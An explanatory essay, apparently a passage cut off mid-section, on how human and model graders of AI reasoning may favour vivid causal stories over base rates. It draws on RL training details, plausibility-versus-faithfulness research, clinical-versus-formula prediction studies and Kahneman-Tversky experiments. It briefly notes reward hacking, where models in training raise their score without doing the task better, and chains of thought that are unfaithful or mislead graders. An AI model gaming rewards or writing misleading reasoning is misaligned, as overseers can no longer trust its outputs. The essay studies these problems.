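# When graders of AI reasoning prefer plausible stories to base rates

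## What does it mean to grade a model's reasoning?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece by probabilities it learned from existing text. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) give an example in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, in which John has 5 apples and gives 2 to Jane. The model writes that John starts with 5, that he gives away 2, and that 5 − 2 = 3, before answering that he has 3 left. Writing these steps improves models' performance on mathematics and common-sense problems, and it gives readers something to check.

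A grader is a person or another model that reads some or all of this output and scores it. In an evaluation, the score only measures the model. Training uses the score as a reward and changes the model so that its output scores higher. A grader's slight preference for one kind of reasoning does limited harm in an evaluation, but in training it can influence the model through millions of samples.

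### One round of training

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and trains it to produce more like the high-scoring ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such training run in detail.

Each training step began with 32 questions from fields such as mathematics and coding. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, which differed because sampling has a random element. A template required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A simple program then scored each response. For mathematics, it compared the final result with the known one, and for code, it ran the model's program on test cases. The model earned rewards for right answers and for keeping to the format.

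The training algorithm then compared the responses within each group of 16. It took each response's reward, subtracted the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 responses keep to the format and 4 reach the right answer. The average reward for accuracy is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Finally, the algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to make text with a positive number more probable and text with a negative number less probable, with some limits on how much the model could change at once. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the model becomes "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others." After 10,400 such steps, or roughly five million responses, the model's score on a hard mathematics competition had risen from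 15.6% to 77.9%.

The scoring program checked only the answer, not the quality of the reasoning. But the +1.73 applies to every piece of text in a right response, including the reasoning. So rewarding only answers still makes the reasoning that comes before right answers more likely, regardless of how it reads.

### What the grader can score

A grader that scores only the final answer gives an outcome reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if not. This reward is easy to compute wherever a checker exists, but you can't tell from a 0 which step went wrong.

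A process reward adds up scores for the individual steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) got such scores by giving annotators a school mathematics problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asking them to find the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and everything from the mistake onwards as incorrect.

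Their results also show why it is useful to grade reasoning as well as answers. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of problems wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model that learned to imitate human-written solutions. But among the problems each model got right, raters found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. The step-error figures are rough, because people often disagreed about whether a step was wrong, even with a reference solution beside them. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both raters must see the error and 31.7% if one is enough.

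Then there is grading by overall impression, where the grader reads two responses and picks the better one. People are slow at this, so developers often collect a stock of such choices and train a reward model, a second model that predicts which text a grader would prefer. The standard version gives each text a number r and assumes that

P(grader prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If graders chose A over B three times in four, the reward model's fitted scores for the two differ by about 1.1, and the model in training then gets that much more reward whenever it writes like A instead of B. The data record which text the graders chose, but not why. One grader may have checked every line, and another may have liked the tone. Some developers skip the reward model and ask a language model to judge directly. A widely used prompt for this, which Lambert reprints, lists accuracy as one of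 six qualities to consider, along with others such as depth and creativity.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, think that training on human preferences works for broad qualities such as helpfulness but suits reasoning badly, because reasoning has to meet a stricter standard than surface coherence. Scoring each step, which developers call a process reward, doesn't guarantee that the reasoning meets that standard either. A grader who has no reference solution and can't work out independently whether a step is right has to judge whether it looks right, so the process reward becomes a reward for steps that look convincing.

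Real training mixes these methods. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for mathematics and code, because models in long training runs find ways to raise the score without doing the task any better (reward hacking). It did use them for general requests, where the helpfulness reward covered only the final summary and the harmlessness reward covered the reasoning as well. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, since people found mixed English and Chinese hard to read. This made performance slightly worse, which DeepSeek knowingly accepted for the sake of readability. AI companies have also exposed reasoning to graders by accident.

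### Plausible, faithful, accurate

"Good reasoning" can mean at least three things. Reasoning is plausible if it convinces the grader. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Accuracy is how close the answer, or the stated probability, comes to what is true or what happens.

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from research on explaining the decisions of machine-learning systems. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separated descriptive explanations from persuasive ones and warned that tuning explanations to human evaluations could perpetuate people's cognitive biases. Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) used the words "plausible" and "faithful" in a dispute over whether attention, one component of a language model, explains the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg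 (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew on both works for the definitions that later researchers have mostly adopted. They added that evaluators should not ask people whether an explanation is faithful, a rule that many evaluations break. People can't see how the model reached its decision, so their judgement measures plausibility. Agarwal and colleagues applied the distinction to chains of thought.

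Each of these qualities can occur without the others. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, writes the explanations. These will be plausible because they sound like something a person would say, but they aren't faithful because nothing makes them reflect how the system decided.

A chain of thought can be plausible but inaccurate if it goes wrong early and then proceeds sensibly from the error. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that such reasoning can mislead a weak grader. A small model judged answers to factual questions, and 23.2% of the answers were correct. The model accepted 57.8% of the answers, and it accepted more when it could also read the reasoning.

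The least familiar combination is reasoning that is faithful but inaccurate. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 without carrying the 1. It writes that 7 and 5 make 12, so the last digit is 2, and that 1 and 2 make 3, so the answer is 32. If the model did compute the sum that way, its written reasoning is faithful even though it contains a mistake.

Faithfulness is also the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers have evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful, but they must rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating those tests as an open problem.

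Plausibility is still a useful signal when it goes along with accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlighting reveals nothing about how the system works, but users would do better with it because they would trust the answers with nicer-looking explanations, and those answers would be right.

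### One positive test

A base rate is how often something occurs in a relevant group of cases, before anyone looks at the details of a particular case. Suppose a condition affects 1% of people, and a test comes up positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the condition?

Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, uses these numbers for breast cancer screening and works the answer out by counting. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of the 10 test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, about 89 test positive anyway. That makes 98 positive tests, 9 of them from women with cancer, and 9/98 is about 9%. Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

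(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09.

When Gigerenzer put the question to 160 gynaecologists, 60% answered 80% to 90%, and 19% answered 1%. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, he also describes an earlier, more informal study by the physician David Eddy, which used slightly different numbers. About 95 in 100 doctors in that study put the chance at around 75%, but the right answer was 7.7%.

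Now imagine two models that write a rationale for this case. One tells a story:

> The test looks for a marker that the condition leaves in the blood, and it finds the marker in nine out of ten people who have the condition. This patient tested positive. The obvious explanation is that the condition left the marker in the patient's blood. The chance that the patient has the condition is about 90%.

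The other counts:

> Of 1,000 people like this patient, about 10 have the condition, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the other 990 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 people who test positive have the condition, which makes the chance about 9%.

The story reads better than the count. It follows one patient, each sentence gives the cause of the next, and it reaches the conclusion most readers expected. Nearly everything in it is true. The error is treating the share of sick people who test positive as the share of positive people who are sick. This is easy to miss because the story leaves out the 990 healthy people, and a missing fact is harder to mark wrong than a false one. The count is mostly about people other than the patient, it gives no causes, and its conclusion seems too harsh on a test that catches 90% of cases.

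Some of this disadvantage comes from presentation. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, gave 577 medical students one problem of this type in percentages and one in counts. Before any teaching, about a third solved the percentage problem and 68% solved the count problem. The problems also differed in subject (one was about poisonous mushrooms, the other about a choir), so the format may not explain the whole gap. Still, presenting a correct rationale in counts can probably make it a good deal more convincing without changing the inference.

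The count also depends on the comparison class, the group of similar past cases that supplies the base rate. Here that group is "people like this patient". If the patient had come in with symptoms, 1% would be the wrong starting point and the true chance would be higher. Details of a case can therefore matter, and a grader can reasonably value them, but the story above contains no such details and uses less of the same information than the count does.

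A single outcome may not settle which rationale was better. Nine of the 98 patients do have the condition, and for those nine the story's 90% was the closer guess. The difference shows up over many cases, and the usual measure of it is the Brier score. Take the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the patient has the condition, 0 if not), square it, and average over the cases. Lower is better. For the 98 patients with positive tests:

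Saying 90% every time: (9 × 0.1² + 89 × 0.9²) / 98 ≈ 0.74  
Saying 9% every time: (9 × 0.91² + 89 × 0.09²) / 98 ≈ 0.08

Someone who shrugged and said 50% every time would score 0.25, far better than the story.

### What the grader already believes

The evaluator prior is what the grader believed before reading the reasoning, while the base rate is a fact about the world. The two may not match, but when they do, reasoning that fits the grader's beliefs also fits the facts, so it isn't quite right to say that graders should simply stop rewarding what they already believe.

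The Brier score makes this exact. Let p be the true chance and b the grader's belief, and suppose that training pushes the model all the way to saying b. Its expected score is then

p(1 − p) + (b − p)².

The first term, about 0.08 in the example, is unavoidable for anyone who knows only that the test was positive. The second term is the added error from agreeing with the grader, which is zero when b equals p and about 0.65 when b is 90%.

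Gigerenzer's gynaecologists show how much can hang on b. After a single teaching session, 87% of them could do the calculation. Suppose that someone had asked one of these doctors, before the session and again after it, to pick the more convincing of the two rationales above. The texts would be the same and so would the instruction, but the choice could well flip. (Nobody ran this test. The doctors estimated a probability and did not grade anyone's reasoning.)

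Prior beliefs may also affect how people grade explanations. In one common method, people read an explanation of a model's behaviour and then try to predict the model's output. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that this is easier when the model does what people already expected, so an explanation can get credit for a prediction that came from the reader's prior beliefs.

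The formula assumes the worst case, in which the grader rewards only agreement. Real graders can change their minds. If a grader starts at 90%, reads the count and sees that it is right, they will reward the count, and grading for plausibility does no harm. It does harm only when the grader's belief is wrong and the better argument fails to change it. We need evidence on how often that happens to know whether scoring plausibility favours reasoning that matches graders' priors at the expense of accuracy.

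## What did seventy years of comparing experts with formulas find?

Graders who judge whether a rationale is plausible often have their own view of the case, usually reached by thinking over the details. Psychologists and sociologists have tested the accuracy of such views since the 1920s, mostly in people who make predictions as part of their job, such as psychiatrists, parole interviewers and admissions committees. The researchers usually compare the expert's predictions with those of a simple formula.

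### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the question its standard form in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*: if a person and a fixed rule have the same information about a case, which predicts the outcome more accurately? In clinical judgement, the person combines the information informally, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a rule combines it, and anyone who applies the rule gets the same result. The rule can be an equation, a table or a simple tally.

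Meehl's question was only about how to combine information, which could be of any kind. A psychiatrist can form an impression from a page of test scores, and a clerk can add up impressions that a psychiatrist has recorded as ratings.

The sociologist Ernest Burgess compared experts with a formula in 1928, for the Illinois parole board. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, knew of no earlier comparison. Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and counted the favourable ones, giving each the same weight. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable facts committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than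 five.

Prison psychiatrists had also made predictions. When they expected a man to keep to his parole, one of them was right 85% of the time and another 80%. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. Burgess's count, with a cut-off at ten favourable facts, scored 86% and 51%. It also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided. (Grove and Meehl's account differs a little. It has three psychiatrists, who did slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure.)

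A 1941 psychiatric study by Wittman shows more clearly that how the information is combined is what matters. Wittman made a scale from 30 ratings of each patient's history and examination to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of the ratings were very impressionistic, such as whether the patient's character was more "anal" or more "oral". Wittman chose the weights by judgement, based on what earlier studies had reported. The hospital's psychiatrists made their own predictions at a conference before treatment began. The scale was correct for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%, calculated from figures that Grove and Meehl reprint. The hospital's staff also judged how well each patient had done afterwards, which probably raised the psychiatrists' score.

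Some psychologists objected that rates in a group can't tell you about an individual. Gordon Allport, whom Recht quotes, argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent doesn't have an 80% chance of reoffending. That person either will or won't, for reasons of their own. Grove and Meehl reply with a story about a dictator who makes you play Russian roulette and lets you choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with five live rounds and the other with one. You will only do this once, but you would still care which gun you used. They accept that there is a real, related difficulty. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and someone has to choose the comparison class. But clinicians who rely on their experience of similar patients have the same difficulty.

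### The pooled results

By 1954 there were about 20 comparisons, and Meehl found that the formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one. Grove and Meehl think the exception was really a tie.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the best-known later review, pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. It included only studies in which clinicians and formulas made predictions about the same people and the clinicians had at least as much information as the formulas. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

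In one version of the count, Grove and Meehl treated a study as a tie unless the gap between formula and clinician was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and 64 were ties. The eight studies favoring clinicians had no subject or profession in common, so the reviewers couldn't identify an area where clinicians do better. Experience and professional training made little or no difference.

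Formulas were seldom less accurate than experts and often more accurate, but nearly half of the studies were ties. Meehl counted ties in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. That is sensible for a hospital, but a tie is not evidence that human judgement is less accurate.

A second review, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, found much the same. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, the review covered 67 studies and found that formulas had a 13% advantage, or 17% for predictions of violence and crime. Recht reports that, of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician.

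In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) made the same comparison for hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. They measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
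| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic success | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had information that the formula lacked, but the formula's figure for job performance is more than 50% higher than theirs. These numbers may somewhat overstate the formulas' accuracy, because weights that fit one group of applicants closely will fit the next group less well. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes but didn't reverse for any.

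The evidence on violence and reoffending used to be weaker than people thought. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, examined nine earlier reviews and found that none had compared risk assessment tools directly with unaided judgement. Of the 46 underlying studies, 89% had serious flaws. Many used decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner, in place of recorded predictions.

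The same group then did the missing review. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, registered their plan in advance and included only studies that compared the two directly. They found 31, with 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgement did, and this remained true after the reviewers allowed for flaws in the studies. (Tools that leave the final rating to the assessor, after a fixed list of factors, seem to do about as well as purely mechanical ones.)

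Medicine is the main exception. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, a review of 41 studies, compared doctors with statistical models at predicting how patients would fare. The measure was roughly the chance of ranking a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies as having a high risk of bias, so this is poor evidence for either side, but it doesn't show a large advantage for models.

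One possible reason is that doctors examine their patients and models don't. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, discuss a 1989 study of intensive care in which a specialist beat a scoring system called APACHE-II. The specialist had seen the patients, taken their histories and read the X-rays, so we can't tell from the study whether the specialist won by combining the information better or by having more of it. This problem arises only when the clinician wins, because extra information can't explain why a clinician does no better than the formula. A later version, APACHE-III, did beat doctors' judgement.

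### Why formulas usually win

The lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates the reasons. Take a set of cases and the cues available for each, such as test scores and interview ratings. Now find the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the outcomes, and a second weighted sum that best predicts the judge's own predictions. Each sum leaves something unexplained. The standard fitting method makes these leftovers uncorrelated with the cues, so the judge's accuracy divides neatly into two parts:

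r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between predictions and outcomes.
- R_e is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues.
- R_s is how closely the judge's predictions follow the weighted sum fitted to them. It is low if the judge weights the same cue heavily in one case and lightly in the next.
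- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge's usual weights are close to the right ones.
- C is the correlation between the leftovers. It is above zero if the judge tends to depart from the usual weights in the right direction, in cases where the outcome also departs from the formula.

Suppose that R_e is 0.5, G is 0.9, R_s is 0.8 and C is 0. The best formula's accuracy is 0.5, and the judge's is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. If we replace the judge with the weighted sum that imitates the judge, accuracy rises to 0.45. The sum uses the judge's slightly wrong weights but applies them consistently, so R_s becomes 1.

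This also happens with real judges. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported in 1970 that models of judges predict better than the judges themselves, and Kuncel and colleagues describe this as a consistent finding. It is strange because each model is built only from the judge's own predictions, without any data on outcomes.

A judge's inconsistency could reflect insight. Someone who gives extra weight to one applicant's work history may have noticed something in the interview that makes it more relevant. If so, C will be above zero. In the example above, C would have to be about 0.17 for the judge to match the judge's own model, and about 0.27 to match the best formula. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is usually zero or very small in practice. Dawes and colleagues agree that only the part of a judgement that a weighted sum can reproduce predicts anything.

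Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, argued in 1979 that formulas with equal weights also predict well, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. Suppose two cues correlate at 0.5 with each other and the ideal formula counts the first one double. Counting them equally gives totals that correlate at 0.98 with the ideal formula's. Burgess's count of 21 facts was an equal-weight formula. Fitted weights did better than simple sums in the 136 studies, so weights still matter. But this similarity in totals helps explain why G tends to be high. Judges mostly know which cues are good signs and which are bad, and that knowledge alone is enough for their weighting to give results close to the ideal formula's.

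Extra information can also do harm. A person given extra material will probably make some use of it, whereas a formula uses only its set inputs. Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study in which Sarbin asked college counsellors to predict new students' grades. The counsellors had each student's aptitude score and school grades, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview. A formula that used only the aptitude score and school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.35. Grove and colleagues likewise found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the information included a clinical interview. These studies only compare people with formulas, though. To show that the extra material itself lowers accuracy, an experiment has to give it to some judges and withhold it from others.

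Experts still have something to contribute. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are effective at collecting information but less effective at combining it. The clearest example is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, summarised by Dawes and colleagues. Pathologists looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant, then rated overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the nine ratings did predict survival, modestly but significantly, so the pathologists had seen useful information on the slides that their overall rating failed to capture.

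Parole interviewers in Pennsylvania had a similar problem in the late 1970s. The parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. Interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of future crime, and a one-year follow-up compared these ratings with what happened. None of the ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula using three facts that the interviewers also had (type of offence, number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) reached 0.22. But 0.22 is also low. The formula predicted better than the interviewers did, but it still missed most of what decided whether a parolee stayed out of trouble.

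### Broken legs and costly mistakes

Meehl thought of the best counterexample himself. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance of a cinema trip near zero, while the table still gives 90%. No table lists every accident that might keep someone at home, but people are good at noticing them.

In a case like this, the person is plainly right to overrule the formula. But many other reasons can feel as decisive as a broken leg. Changing the forecast from 90% to 0 whenever there seems to be a special reason improves the Brier score only if the professor stays at home on more than 55% of those Fridays. With an actual broken leg, that will be nearly all of them. But if the special reason is that the professor looked tired on Thursday, it might be 15%, and then the change raises the average error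 from 0.13 to 0.85. Meehl proposed counting how often people are right when they say a case is different, and ignoring them if the formula does better.

Dawes and colleagues report a few such counts. In one experiment, people had to say which of two baseball players had won an annual award. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Anyone who always followed this rule would have got 14 answers right. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged below 14, and the knowledgeable ones did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. Goldberg had earlier given clinicians a rule for telling psychosis from neurosis, and they too did worse than the rule. Dawes and colleagues admit that few contexts have been studied. The two experiments show that people overrule formulas too often, but not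 that they should never do so, because neither experiment contained anything as decisive as a broken leg.

Another objection is that some mistakes are worse than others. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act whenever the chance of disease is above 10%. Such a doctor will raise many false alarms and look inaccurate if all mistakes are counted equally. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that diagnostic rules were rarely better than doctors, and concluded that the differences probably came from different thresholds for calling a case positive. Which method is better then depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

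This is a good objection to studies that only count correct calls, but not to formulas themselves, because a formula that gives a probability can also use the 10% threshold. Someone must first state how bad each kind of error is, though, and doctors often weigh this without putting a number on it.

### When the result applies

Recht thinks the comparison is a "rigged game" that statistical rules win "almost by definition". Recht's argument starts from Meehl's rules, under which all cases with identical data must get the same prediction. As in the screening example, the average Brier score for each such group is best when the prediction equals the rate at which the outcome occurs in that group. The ideal predictor is therefore a table of rates, and this follows from the decision to score predictions by their average. Other ways of scoring give different ideal predictions, but they too depend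 only on the rates and the scoring rule.

That claim is slightly too strong, because the argument describes the best possible rule, which someone could work out only after seeing all the outcomes. Burgess's crude count of favourable facts was far from that rule, so a good psychiatrist could have come closer to the true rates. It took empirical research to show that psychiatrists and other experts seldom do.

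Recht is more convincing on the conditions under which formulas outperform experts. There must be only a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner reoffends. The data must be machine-readable, though this now includes a good deal of ordinary text. Predictions must be judged only by how well they do on average. The future must also resemble the past, and it often stops doing so. Some medical risk scores become ineffective within years but stay in use for decades. Outside these conditions, the studies provide little evidence. Meehl considered clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions.

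### From predicting to grading

In these studies, experts predicted what would happen to a prisoner, a patient or an applicant, and researchers checked whether they were right. None of the studies asked anyone to grade reasoning, so applying the results to graders is an inference, and some parts of that inference are safer than others.

This research applies most safely to what graders believe before they read anything. Suppose a model explains why a certain company will go bankrupt, and a grader must judge whether the explanation is convincing. The grader probably already has some idea of how likely bankruptcy is. If that idea comes from thinking over the company's details, it is a clinical judgement, like those of the loan officers in a 1976 study that Dawes and colleagues cite. The officers were right about 74% of firms, and a formula was right about 82%. The research gives a reason to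 expect the grader's estimate to be further from the true chance than a simple formula's. But it doesn't show how easily a grader gives up that estimate after reading a better argument.

Treating the grade itself as a clinical judgement is riskier. The two are alike in that a grader who gives one overall mark has to combine many cues, such as whether the facts are right, whether each step follows and whether the reasoning considers how often such things happen. One could even write the lens equation for graders, with the accuracy of the reasoning as the outcome and the mark as the judgement. But graders can sometimes check the reasoning as they mark it, while parole interviewers had no way to check their predictions at the time. If a model writes that 17 and 25 make 32, the grader can add them up. The comparison works best for forecasts, diagnoses and similar cases, where the grader can follow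 every step and still not know whether the conclusion is true.

Feedback may also matter. In a 2018 experiment that Viljoen and colleagues discuss in their 2021 review, untrained people read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. But they learned after each of their 50 predictions whether they had been right, which clinicians seldom do. When other researchers repeated the experiment without feedback in 2020, the tools did significantly better than the people. A grader who marks rationales about events that haven't happened yet also gets no feedback.

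A reward model is more or less a model of the graders, and it applies the same standard every time. If Goldberg's finding about models of judges carries over, a reward model could judge better than the graders it learned from, because it drops their inconsistency. But it still weighs the evidence as they do. If a grader erratically prefers the story on one day and the count on the next, these choices largely cancel out over many samples. If graders steadily give too much weight to a vivid causal story, the reward model will learn to do the same, and training will push the model being trained towards such stories at every step. So although a low G and a low R_s lower a single judge's accuracy in the same way in the lens equation, a low G is probably much worse in training.

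The prediction studies can't show whether graders give stories too much weight, because the researchers recorded what the experts predicted but not which arguments convinced them.

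## Why does a good story outweigh a base rate?

From the early 1970s, psychologists studied what convinces people by giving different groups the same case with one thing changed, such as the base rate, a detail or the order of the evidence. They then compared what the groups believed.

Bayes' rule sets the standard for how much a description of one case should change anyone's mind. It is easiest to see with odds:

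odds after the description = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The base rate gives the odds that a claim is true before you read a description offered as evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such a description would appear if the claim were true than if it were false. If it would appear equally often either way, the ratio is 1 and the description should not change the odds, however well it reads.

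### Engineers and lawyers

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave 85 people five short descriptions of men. The people were told that the five had been picked at random from descriptions psychologists had written of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Another 86 people got the same five descriptions but were told that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups estimated how likely each man was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One of the men, Jack, was a careful, conservative 45-year-old who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

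It's hard to say how much Jack's puzzles should count as evidence, but the experiment doesn't depend on the answer. The odds before the description are 70/30 in one group and 30/70 in the other, so whatever the likelihood ratio is, the odds after it should be about 5.4 times as high in the first group. If people who heard "30 engineers" put the chance at 50%, people who heard "70 engineers" should put it at about 84%. Averaged over all five descriptions, the actual estimates were 50% and 55%.

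People understood the base rates. When asked about a man with no description, they answered 30% in one group and 70% in the other. The form also described Dick, a married 30-year-old of high ability whose colleagues liked him. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this description to fit either profession equally well, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and the answers should have stayed at 30% and 70%. Instead, the median answer was 50% in both groups, which shows that people dropped the base rate when given a description, even an uninformative one.

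Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how likely something is by how well the details resemble their picture of a typical case, which they called representativeness. In another of their studies, 114 psychology graduate students read about Tom W., a tidy-minded and unsociable student, and ranked nine subjects by how likely he was to be studying them. Their rankings correlated at 0.97 with a second group's rankings of how much Tom resembled the typical student of each subject, and at −0.65 with a third group's estimates of how many students each subject had.

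More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education. The third group had estimated that the two fields made up 7% and 20% of graduate students, so the description would need a likelihood ratio of about 3 to make them equally likely. A good description could easily have that, but this one came from personality tests that the psychology students distrusted. Their median guess was that such tests would correctly identify someone's subject 23% of the time.

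### Details that make a claim less likely

The engineer problem needs some arithmetic, so people might simply have found it hard. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) used a problem that needs none. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

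Perhaps participants took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by having another group rate each statement separately, and 82% still rated the longer one higher. When the short statement became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the figure fell to 57%. So wording probably accounts for some of the errors, but not most.

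They also ran a test that comes close to grading reasoning. They asked 58 students which of two arguments about Linda was more convincing. The valid one was that some bank tellers aren't feminists and Linda could be one of those. The other was that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Most of the students (65%) chose the second argument.

In a similar problem about rolls of a die, students could win $25 by betting on one of several sequences. About 65% of those playing for real money chose a sequence that was necessarily less likely than another option, as did 62% of those who only imagined the bet. But when Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students the arguments for each choice and asked which was correct, 76% picked the valid one. Reading a valid argument seems to help, and it helps much more with dice than with a person whose character readers can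 picture.

Extra detail is especially persuasive when it supplies a cause. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group, mostly professional analysts, for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The second event is a special case of the first, but the second group gave it more than three times the probability.

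The first group may have given too low an estimate because they hadn't thought of Poland. If so, the mistake was theirs, and the second group had learned of a real way for relations to break down. That doesn't explain the Linda result, where people saw both statements together. Graders of forecasts would also still have a problem, because how likely an outcome seems depends on which routes to it the writer happens to mention.

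Detail also has some legitimate value. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. A grader who prefers the more specific of two rationales may be rewarding this usefulness. This becomes a problem when someone treats the grade as a measure of how likely the rationale is to be true.

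### The same evidence in story order

In interviews, jurors who chose different verdicts had different stories about the crime, but they could have chosen a verdict first and made up the story afterwards. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) tested whether the stories affect the verdicts, using mock-jury experiments that kept the evidence fixed and changed only how easy it was to make a story from it.

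They had 130 students listen to a summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution and then 50 for the defence. Each side's statements came either in the order in which the events had happened (story order) or in the order in which witnesses had described them at the trial (witness order). The students then chose between murder and not guilty. These were the shares who chose murder:

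| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

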